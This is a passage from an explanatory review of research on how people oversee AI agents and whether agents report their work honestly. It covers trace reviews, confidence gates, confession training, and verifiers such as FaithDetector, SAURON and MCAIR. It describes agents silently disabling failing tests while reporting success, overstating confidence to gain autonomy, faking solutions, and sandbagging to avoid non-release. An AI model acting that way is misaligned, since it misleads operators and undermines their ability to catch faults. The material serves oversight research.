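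Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the trace, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly stated that it had met it. The ticks looked like the results of an inspection but repeated the agent's own claims. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

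With only 12 participants, all these effects are uncertain. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval for each, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data:

- For the time taken to find errors, the interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, or from a very large saving to a slight slowdown. Across all answers, the average saving was only 12 seconds.
- For accuracy, it runs from −0.52 to 0.94. The study failed to detect a meaningful gain, but it can't rule out a large one, or a medium-sized loss.
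- For confidence in missed errors, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. This result rests on 22 judgements, some of them by the same people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Samples of this size are better for finding the kinds of mistakes people make than for measuring how often they make them. The pizza order is enough to show that someone can read a false statement in a trace and believe it. The third study may also have missed a difference between the interfaces, because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which they might not bother to do at work.

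### Four shortcuts that developers use

Developers who use agents every day have also found ways to avoid reading everything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched their agents work, and instead put effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. When reviewing, they relied on four rules of thumb.

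One way to judge an agent's work is to treat its plan as a faithful account of what it did. One developer looked only at the plan and the result, and said, "I don't care what it does in between." But a plan is a good guide to what an agent did only if the agent consistently follows its plans, and another developer complained that agents sometimes go off on a tangent. If reports also tend to match the plan when the agent has departed from it, a developer who compares the report with the plan will miss some of those departures.

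Developers also treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. They are judging the agent's dependability, using test results as its record. One developer had the agent run the tests and show the results because these are easier to review than code. Another thought that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. Several acknowledged that this shortcut is only as reliable as the tests themselves. The 212 passing tests in the refund system don't show whether the agent disabled three others.

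Developers mainly skim an agent's work rather than try to understand it fully. They glance over function names, summaries of changes and the agent's stated reasons, and expect anything seriously wrong to stand out. One developer compared the changes with the agent's reasons and could see that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can reveal a change with no stated purpose, but it won't necessarily reveal a mistaken reason, because the change can still match it.

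Finally, developers trust the agent where they lack the knowledge to judge it. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Without understandability, the developer has to rely on the agent's dependability in work they could judge, which may not carry over to Go. This is close to what Muir called faith. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

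### Necessary adaptations, or unseen errors?

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. They draw on bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information look for a good enough result instead of the best one. A developer who read everything an agent produced would lose much of the time the agent saved. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Many split their work into small tasks, which leaves less to miss in a quick review.

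A single error can pass all four shortcuts. Suppose the programmer's agent wrongly believes that the shop never refunds part of an order. It makes an otherwise sensible plan and follows it. It writes tests based on the same belief, and they pass. Its summary reads well, and the programmer doesn't know the payment library well enough to see what is missing. She may feel she has four reasons to accept the code, but all four depend on the same mistaken belief.

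The interviews don't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked developers how they worked but didn't check their code for errors. A shortcut may be worth using if it misses one serious fault a year, but probably not if it misses a fault every week. The developers' tasks were also relatively small, so their experience is a poor guide to reviewing four hours of work.

### Where attention goes

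Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, saw the same habits form during a single task. Four engineers used the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. They paid the most attention while planning, and most of them carefully reread the conversation. While the agent worked, two looked away from the screen. At the end, they checked the resulting spreadsheet but largely ignored the code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could reliably explain what the first one did.

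A sample of four can't establish a general decline, and forgetting the number of functions isn't an error of judgement if the spreadsheet is right. It is more telling that the one engineer who looked closer did so after noticing inconsistencies in the output. That engineer gave the agent clearer instructions until the inconsistencies were gone, while the others saw nothing wrong and stopped. If an agent's mistakes didn't show in its output, users like these would have no reason to investigate.

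In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, several practitioners skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because it took too much time or contained too much information. One thought that reading it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". How closely the practitioners supervised agents depended on risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure.

Even people who watch the agent can miss what matters. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as false claims that a product is nearly sold out. It reports that supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But four participants admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent selected and had overlooked manipulation that affected other products.

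*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing control between a person and an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed. Agreeing on a plan may therefore prevent errors without making people better at catching the ones that remain. No strategy was best on every measure of participants' opinions.

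### Do experienced users check less?

The largest body of evidence on behaviour comes from Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could let the agent proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

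Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. An agent that never pauses for approval may work longer in each turn, which leaves more time for an interruption. People made 17% of the interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption isn't always a sign of vigilance. The data also cover only people who joined since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

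Later figures are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of its plans. The higher rejection rate for plans fits the greater care that Catalan and colleagues saw during planning, although users may also reject a sound plan because they want something different.

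We can't tell from a 97% approval rate whether people read the requests, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic therefore tested this directly. In its test, 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, partway through, received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more others.

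These testers could see the command itself, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's description. But they had little to lose in a test environment, and developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the results to support an automatic check that replaces most of these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

### Why unchecked work does not prove overtrust

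Accepting work unchecked is reliance, which is different from trust, so this evidence doesn't by itself show that people trust agents too much, though some probably do. As with the 140 tasks, an operator who knows an agent's failure rate exactly may still be right to skip a check if a missed fault would be easy to repair.

The testers who approved dangerous commands may have been bored rather than trusting, and the falling refusal rate could reflect fatigue. The participant who noticed the unofficial aquarium website went ahead despite having a specific doubt. Relying more on an agent can also be appropriate when its work has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If both figures are accurate, intervening less was at least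 a change in the right direction.

The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closest of those here to measuring overtrust, because it recorded participants' confidence in answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. But a rating of 4.82 out of 7 isn't a probability, so the ratings can show that people were as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones, but not how much they overestimated the agent.

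## Does a system have reason to report honestly?

A developer who rewards reports that look good can unintentionally train an agent to overstate its results. Suppose two versions of the coding agent make the same repair to the refund system and disable the same three failing tests. One reports that it disabled them, while the other reports only that all 212 tests passed. A grader who sees only the reports will probably prefer the second, and training will then make reports like it more common, even if the agent has no aim of misleading anyone.

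*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model on people's judgements of its output. If the people judging see only part of what happened, training can favour behaviour that makes the work look better than it is.

A report may be wrong because the agent made an error, because training biased it, or because it chose words for their effect on the operator. An agent might misread a test result, for example, and a clearer display might prevent that error. An agent trained into a habit of announcing success will do so whoever is reading, and correcting the habit requires changing what training rewards. When an agent chooses a report for its effect, the report depends on what the reader is likely to do with it. An experimenter can test for this by keeping the work the same and changing what the agent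 stands to gain. If the reports change, neither an error nor a fixed habit explains the difference. The change still wouldn't prove a conscious plan, because training can also teach a model to respond to such cues.

### Why a reward for autonomy favours overstatement

Some systems decide how much freedom an agent gets by asking how confident it is. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that states its confidence before acting and a gate that lets it act alone if the figure is high enough. They assume that:

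- the agent knows its chance of success, and the operator doesn't
- on some tasks, even the best available action is less likely to succeed than the gate requires
- the agent earns a reward for accurate confidence, and a further reward for its work if the gate approves it.

Suppose the gate lets an agent act alone only if it reports at least 90% confidence, and the best available repair has a 50% chance of working. The most helpful agent would choose that repair. If it is also perfectly calibrated, it must report 50% confidence, and the gate will block the repair. An agent therefore can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and able to act alone on every task all at once.

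An agent can be any two of helpful, calibrated and autonomous, but not all three. If it is helpful and calibrated, it asks for permission. If it is helpful and autonomous, it overstates its confidence. If it is calibrated and autonomous, it does something safer but less useful, such as posting a warning on a refund page.

This part of the proof follows almost directly from the purpose of the gate, since a gate that stops unreliable work must stop an agent that honestly reports it. It doesn't show that an agent will overstate its confidence. That depends on the rewards, which Lovén and colleagues model with the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If *p* is the true chance of success, *t* the gate's threshold, *A* the reward for approval and *C* the size of the accuracy penalty, overstating pays when:

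*A* > *C*(*t* − *p*)²

"Pays" here means only that overstating earns more reward on average. The agent doesn't have to work this out, because training tends to reinforce whatever earns more. But a training process that tries only small changes may stay with honest reports, because moving from 50% to 55% loses points without passing the gate.

### A payoff example

Suppose approval is worth 12 points and the penalty is 300 times the squared difference between the reported chance of success and the outcome, scored as 1 for success and 0 for failure. On the repair with a 50% chance, an honest report loses 75 points whether or not the repair works. A claim of 90% loses 3 points if it works and 243 if it fails, or 123 on average. Overstating therefore loses an average of 48 extra points to gain 12, so the system does better by reporting honestly.

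This assumes that the developer scores every job, as Lovén and colleagues do in their model. If she can establish the outcome of only one job in ten, the average extra penalty falls to 4.8 points and overstating pays. It stops paying once she scores more than a quarter of the jobs. The level depends on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty multiplier | Extra penalty on a scored job | Share of jobs above which honesty pays |
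|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 points | None, even if she scores every job |
| 100 | 16 points | 75% |
| 300 | 48 points | 25% |
| 1,200 | 192 points | 6.25% |

She has to choose at random which jobs to score. If she scored only jobs with low stated confidence, the system would lose 75 points for honestly reporting 50% and none for falsely reporting 90%.

Even with large penalties, a system has an incentive to overstate chances just below the threshold. With a multiplier of 300 and every job scored, a system that reports an 85% chance as 90% loses less than one point and gains 12. It comes out ahead by overstating any true chance between 70% and 90%. An operator who knows the rewards can allow for this by raising the threshold. If she is happy to approve any job with at least a 70% chance, she can set the threshold at 90%, and exactly those jobs will be approved. Lovén and colleagues prove that this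 works when the accuracy penalty is large enough and approval is worth the same on every task. But the operator has to learn the rewards from the developer.

A more gradual gate has the opposite problem. If the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, the system's best report is only two points too high, but the gate approves the 50% repair 52% of the time.

Lovén and colleagues also require calibration on each task, since good calibration on average can hide poor resolution. An agent that reported 85% confidence on all 140 tasks would pass an 80% gate even on the unusual ones, and an audit comparing average confidence with average success would not reveal the problem.

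### What happens when software selects by this payoff

To test the incentive, Lovén and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, generate 32 answers to each of 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming. Software then chose among the answers using a payoff like the one above. The chosen answers had an average Brier penalty 41% higher when the payoff included a large reward for passing the gate than when it rewarded accuracy alone.

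The chosen answers also clustered just above the threshold. On questions where the model's success rate was below a 70% threshold, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the software made no selection. Selecting for accuracy alone halved the penalty, so selection itself wasn't the cause. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

The experiment shows that a reward for autonomy can distort which reports get selected. It doesn't show that training would have the same effect, because the researchers chose among finished answers and didn't retrain the models. The "reports" were also indirect, since the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. They did this because stated confidence had been useless in an earlier run, where the model claimed complete certainty in 93% of the selected answers.

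### What a designer can change

A designer can't ensure that every task is within the agent's ability, but she can remove the reward for autonomy from whatever produces the report. In one of Lovén and colleagues' remedies, a separate critic, instead of the agent, estimates the chance of success and earns reward only for accuracy. This works only if the critic has as much information about the agent's chances as the agent does. A slightly inaccurate critic will let through some unsuitable tasks near the threshold.

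The other remedy requires the agent to report truthfully and hand difficult jobs to a competent person. The proof assumes that something enforces this rule, since the rewards alone would still favour breaking it. Both remedies keep the reports accurate by giving up full autonomy, which is reasonable for a gate meant to stop some of the work.

### Reputation and the Confidence Game

Reputation might keep agents honest without such arrangements, because an operator who keeps receiving bad work will stop delegating. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this. For each task, a user can do the work herself, which costs more but always succeeds, or pay an agent a fee and risk failure. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low. An honest agent reports this truthfully, while a strategic one reports whichever level will earn it the most in fees,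 which it collects even if the work fails. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how able it is.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents can't be a stable outcome of the two-round game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without looking dishonest. Its incentive to overstate its confidence is strongest when the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure. When one failure could end her trust, the agent must weigh the immediate fee against the future fee it might lose.

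The user learns whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it. If the programmer repairs the refund system herself, she has no result to compare with the agent's report. If the agent reports low confidence on all 40 unusual tasks and she does them all herself, she won't discover that it would have succeeded on 24. The low reports may still change her opinion of the agent, for instance by making it seem modest. An agent that is likely to fail can also protect its reputation by discouraging her from delegating. In the model, though, an agent deliberately under-reports good chances of success only when the user thinks most agents are strategic.

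### How a language model played

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the strategic agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task, so ignorance couldn't explain a false report. They tested 100 combinations of the user's belief in the model's honesty and ability and how much the current fee mattered compared with the next one. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

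The model overstated more often when the user trusted it more, mainly because it predicted that such a user would delegate more readily. Overstatement hardly changed while future fees had most of the weight, then rose by 12 to 16 percentage points once the current fee had enough weight. The theory predicts a jump at that point if one failure could end the user's trust. But the model made the same jump when its reputation was secure, a case in which the theory predicts that it should always overstate.

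The model was less extreme than the theory's strategic agent. It overstated 72% of the time when always overstating would have earned the most. It also estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a confident report, when she always would. A model that predicted users better might overstate more.

Some of the overstatement, however, looks more like habit than strategy. The model overstated at least half the time in 75 of the 100 combinations, although its report could affect its fees in only 64.

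The comparison on real tasks distinguishes the two better. In it, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and gave its confidence, both when asked directly and inside the game.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
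| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model was overconfident even without an incentive to be, which is consistent with error or a bias from training. The game's incentives doubled its overconfidence and made its reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, so an operator couldn't correct the reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

### What overstatement costs the user

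To estimate how much a user loses from strategic reporting, Arghal and colleagues combined the model's measured behaviour with a simulated user who follows a mathematical rule. They calculated how much this user would gain from a perfectly honest agent compared with having no agent. When the user took the strategic agent's reports at face value, she lost 68% of that gain.

Even if the user knew exactly how the agent overstated, she would recover less than a third of the loss. She couldn't recover the rest because the agent gave confident reports on so many hard tasks as well as easy ones. In the earlier formula, a confident report multiplies the odds that the agent will probably succeed by only 0.98/0.56, or about 1.8. The user can become more sceptical of confident reports, but she still can't tell which ones are true.

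The effect of believing reports also depends on the agents' ability. When every agent was strategic, a user who believed their reports was worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents were highly able. Even when all of them were, she lost 36% of the possible gain. But when more than 73% were highly able, she did better than a user who allowed for overstatement and underestimated the agents' ability, because that user turned down too much good work. No people took part, so real users may do better or worse than either of these users.

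### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's "confessions" method is a practical counterpart to the critic in Lovén and colleagues' remedy. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) presents it as an early proof of concept. After giving its main answer, the model writes a second report listing what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any doubts or judgement calls. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a separate language model judged the accuracy of GPT-5's confessions, and admitting a violation didn't reduce the reward for the main answer. Because the model confesses to its own work, it may have access to information that an independent critic lacks.

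Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should often be the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of faking a solution well enough to fool the grader, so training would favour faking it. If a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one with evidence would convince it more often, training would favour admitting the fake.

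One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training continued, the judge got worse at spotting such failures in the main answers. But the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%. A judge may be able to confirm a fault that the model points out, even if it couldn't have found the fault itself.

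In other tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, confession training made the model more likely to admit that the behaviour had caused it to fail an objective. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its confessions were already mostly right before the training. So the training mainly increased admissions of real faults, without a matching rise in false admissions.

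The method sometimes fails. Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to give a false confession when it had misunderstood the task than when it had broken the rules deliberately. ML Safety Newsletter attributes all the observed failures to confusion. A reward for honesty can't make an agent report a mistake it hasn't noticed, and the agent may not notice many of the faults that matter to the programmer.

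Results also got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had reason to score badly because a high score would prevent its release. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. They also warn that a model may answer the questions in a confession honestly but omit problems that nobody thought to ask about. A confession also comes after the work, so it can't undo a faulty release.

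### Can developers reward accuracy directly?

If rewarding reports for looking good makes them misleading, the obvious alternative is to reward accuracy. Developers can do this with the Brier score when they know the outcome, and with confession training when a judge can recognise a true admission. It is still hard to reward a system for reporting a fault that the judge wouldn't find and might not understand.

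Suppose the judge discovers a concealed fault 2% of the time and wrongly rejects an honest explanation of it 10% of the time. If both carry the same penalty, the agent does better by concealing the fault. The developer can reverse this by making the penalty for a concealed fault more than five times the penalty for a rejected explanation, but only if she knows roughly how often the judge misses concealed faults. She can estimate this rate by planting faults, though the agent's own faults may be harder to detect than those she thought to plant.

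*When Your AIs Deceive You* considers correcting for what evaluators couldn't see, but its analysis of that correction assumes that the developer knows what the evaluators believed about the hidden part, which is hard to establish. Training can still improve reports wherever checking a claim is easier than doing the work. For example, a developer can use an action log to reward an agent for admitting that it disabled three tests. But to reward it for an accurate "ready for release", she would have to know whether the code was ready.

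## Which ways of reporting and checking improve calibration?

The measures with the best support give the operator, or a program working for her, evidence that the agent didn't write. Better-designed reports have weaker support, because researchers have tested them more on language models than on people. A measure works if it helps an operator accept good work and reject bad work. A clearer report can fail to do this. The redesigned trace, for example, raised people's confidence in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

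### What should a report contain?

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from the SWE-chat sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. It also classified 339 problem claims from cases where an agent backed down after a user challenged it. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing some real work. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Another reported "All clean" because of a line that showed only that a code checker had run.

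A report should separate what the agent did from the results. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion specify the version of the work, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues for storing each claim, its evidence and any check result separately, so that a reviewer can find every claim that lacks evidence. These are design arguments, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of their proposals on readers' decisions is untested.

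Suppose the agent that repaired the refund system had reported only "All tests pass". A better report on the same work might read:

| | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Moved rounding to the last step of the calculation | Log entry 41 |
| Action | Disabled three failing tests, all for refunds in euros | Log entry 97 |
| Outcome | The other 212 tests passed on the final code | Test run, log entry 112 |
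| Outcome | A trial refund of £10 paid out £10 | Trial, log entry 118 |
| Not done | No trial refund in euros | None |
| Not known | Whether this repair caused the euro tests to fail | None |

The programmer now knows that euro refunds may be broken, so she can hold back the release or limit it to customers who pay in pounds. She can also open entry 112 to confirm that the tests ran after the last code change.

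No log entry supports the last two rows, so they depend on the agent noticing a gap and reporting it. A fixed form helps a little. If every report must fill in the line "Tests disabled", an agent can leave out the three tests only by writing a false number, which won't match the log. But a form can also encourage an agent to mark everything as unverified, which would avoid false claims but leave the programmer unable to tell good work from bad.

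### Does more evidence help the reader?

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much readers could learn from agents' reports on 37 coding tasks. They wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed, and had language models answer them. Models that read only the reports got 52.0% right, compared with 73.6% for models that read everything shown on the agent's screen and 92.7% for models that read the full record.

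In 99 cases where a report touched on something too vaguely to answer a question about it, adding a mention made no difference, but adding evidence raised accuracy by 18.9 points over the mention alone. The researchers knew the correct answers when they chose that evidence, which explains some of the gain. A fairer comparison uses reports that a model rewrote at about the same length after reading the full record. These raised accuracy by about eight points, so the original reports could have been more informative without being longer.

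The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Asking takes little effort, but the programmer has to know what to ask. In one task, the agent had discovered that a password change could crash the site for some users, but its progress reports didn't convey this. Asking "What risks did you notice?" might have prompted the agent to report it, although the study's questions were more specific because their writers had seen the record.

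Experiments with people support providing evidence rather than explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people checking an AI's verdicts on factual claims consistently used the underlying evidence, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), AI-written explanations made people less likely to detect errors in data an AI had extracted from documents.

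The closest test of linked claims is *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). Participants could hover over a chatbot's statement, such as one about visits to a website, and see the steps behind it. They seemed to judge wrong statements as less accurate with these links than with program code or no explanation. This is a gain in discrimination, but the test covered single statements rather than hours of work. The result supports giving the programmer a link to the test run rather than a paragraph on why the repair should work.

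### Checking reports at random

By checking a random sample, the programmer can limit how often the agent's success reports are false. If a share *f* of them are false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When she finds no false ones, the 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which that chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If checks of 30 reports find none false, the upper bound on the share of false reports is 9.5%. With 300 reports, it is 1.0%. If more than 9.5% of reports were false, fewer than one in 20 samples of 30 reports would contain no false ones. The true share may be far lower than the bound.

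The formula assumes that she chooses reports at random, for instance by drawing numbers after they arrive. If she picks the ones that look easy to check, the result applies only to those. The formula also assumes that the agent and its tasks stay the same, so she has to start again when the vendor replaces the model.

The bound also assumes that her checks detect every false report, which is often the weakest assumption. If they catch only a share of false reports, she has to divide the bound by that share. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers. At that detection rate, 30 checks that found no false reports would give a bound of 17.5%. She can measure her own detection rate by having a colleague plant known faults in work she reviews.

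With a single bound, she can calibrate her average trust but can't tell which reports to doubt. For that, she needs a separate sample of each kind of work. If 9 of her 30 clean checks concerned unusual tasks, the bound for those tasks is 28%, which is too high to justify much confidence. She could do her next 20 checks only on unusual tasks.

Random checks are also poor at finding rare disasters. If one success report in 1,000 conceals that the agent deleted customer records, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing every such report. The programmer should therefore also check every job that could do serious damage, such as those that delete data or change how payments work. Yang and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims they rely on when deciding what to merge, deploy or build on. The programmer must keep the results of these targeted checks out of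 the formula, because she didn't choose those jobs at random.

### Evidence the agent did not write

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's success verifiable only if evidence "outside the model's own narrative" can confirm it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks checks by whether passing them guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard they are to pass without doing the work. Software that checks mathematical proofs ranks first, followed by executable tests and physical results, with a model's opinion of its own work last.

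The programmer has no proof checker for refunds, but she can write tests the agent can't edit, or send a real refund and check the bank statement. A second agent's agreement is weaker evidence because agents can share blind spots, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues also warn.

Logs can also support false reports, because they record what a tool returned even if the tool's message was misleading. If a search tool lists 20 documents without disclosing that it stopped at 20, the agent may report that only 20 exist, and the log will appear to support it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared 40 tool messages that lacked such a disclosure with clear versions of the same messages. Agents overclaimed much less with the clear versions in all but one category, and AI verifiers reversed most of their verdicts once they saw the missing information.

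Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gave language models the records of 250 faulty runs. Some faults were plainly visible, such as an endless loop of the same call, but the models identified between 0 and 13 of every 25. One model found far more faults of certain kinds when it could compare the faulty run with a normal one. Programmers might also find more faults by keeping the log of a normal run for comparison, although the study tested only models.

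### Programs that compare claims with evidence

Software can do some of this reading for her. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, in which a language model compares each claim in a report with the agent's log, guided by a list of common errors. They tested it against the same model with only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | One-line request | FaithDetector |
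|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 289 of 484 | 421 of 484 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 78 of 1,872 | 42 of 1,872 |
| Chance that an unflagged claim is unfaithful | 9.8% | 3.3% |

About 20.5% of the claims were unfaithful, so a claim that FaithDetector leaves unflagged deserves much more trust than one nobody has checked. This is strong evidence that the software can distinguish faithful claims from unfaithful ones. However, the researchers used their own labels as the correct answers, and nobody tested whether developers made better decisions with the software's help.

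Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested how much the available evidence matters. Their program, SAURON, checks an agent's work against a list of requirements, using evidence from the log and the final state of the files and accounts. A separate step confirms each finding at its source before SAURON can use it. They compared SAURON with other verifiers on 100 jobs by a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. The scores below combine the share of unmet requirements found with the share of alarms that were right, and 1 is perfect.

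| Verifier | Evidence it can inspect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Log and final state | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | The agent's response only | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Log and final state | 0.52 |

The verifier that saw only the agent's response did poorly, but Agent-as-a-Judge had full access and did worse, so a verifier also has to use the evidence well. In another test, SAURON detected 97% of planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of matching fault-free runs. It cost about $3 per job. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, and the jobs came from the company's internal collection. Each job came with about 26 written requirements. The programmer would have to write such a list herself, and SAURON wouldn't look for faults that her list didn't cover.

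Simpler checks can be almost useless. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied research papers written by AI agents, where the wrong numbers were usually real results from the wrong experiment. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced results. In the refund case, the log might similarly contain "212 passed" from a run before the last change. A stricter checker traced numbers to the experiment that produced them. Reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of claims. The rest were more often right than wrong, so an operator should treat them as unchecked rather than false.

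### What visible results cannot reveal

*The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) tested judging only the finished product, as an operator who distrusts reports might do. An agent wrote code to build 3D scenes containing a house, trees and cars, and a person gave it feedback after looking at each picture but not the code. A scene succeeded only if it had every object, on the ground, at a sensible size and without overlaps. All 30 runs failed, ten at each of three levels of detail in the instructions.

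In the clearest example, the agent checked each new object for collisions with everything, including the ground. Everything touches the ground, so the program ran out of time before placing the trees and cars. The person saw only that objects were missing. The agent then rewrote the placement code but left the house out of the collision check, and objects overlapped. When the person complained about the overlaps, the agent put everything back into the check, and the first fault returned.

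When the researchers added one instruction to leave the ground out of the collision check, the agent succeeded within three cycles in each of three tests. They conclude that visible output isn't enough to reliably locate a fault, because different faults in the code can look the same. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a human check is limited by the layer the person can observe.

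The person in the study correctly judged every scene a failure, so the picture was enough to reject bad work, though not to repair it. The added instruction gave the agent the answer, so the study doesn't show that an ordinary reader would have found it in a log. The study used one evaluator, one kind of task and one family of models, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

An operator who checks the output can still accept faulty work, because a faulty process sometimes gives a correct result. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) planted faults at different stages of systems that look up documents before answering questions. Faults in the document search led to wrong answers in 49 of 50 cases, but many faults in earlier stages left the answer correct. The programmer's £10 trial refund might come out right even if the code mishandles £10.05.

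### Reading an agent's internal states

A language model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing text, are another kind of evidence not written by the agent. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict when an agent would falsely report that it had completed a task. The classifier combines the states from the first step, the last few steps before the report and the report itself.

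The study used 3,210 runs by three small open models. Some tasks were impossible, for example because the agent couldn't open the file it needed. The classifier rated a false report as riskier than a truthful one with a probability of 0.909 to 0.934, depending on the model. The best AI judges, which read the reports and logs, reached 0.825 to 0.844.

MCAIR also uses the classifier to correct the agent. When the risk passes a threshold, the software tells the agent to review its history and disclose any failure or substitute source. This table shows the share of runs that ended in a false claim of completion:

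| Model and instructions | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, told to report failures | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report failures | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average reduction of "40.6%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, and equals about 71% of the original rate. The table also shows that a plain instruction to report failures, which any operator can add, helped considerably.

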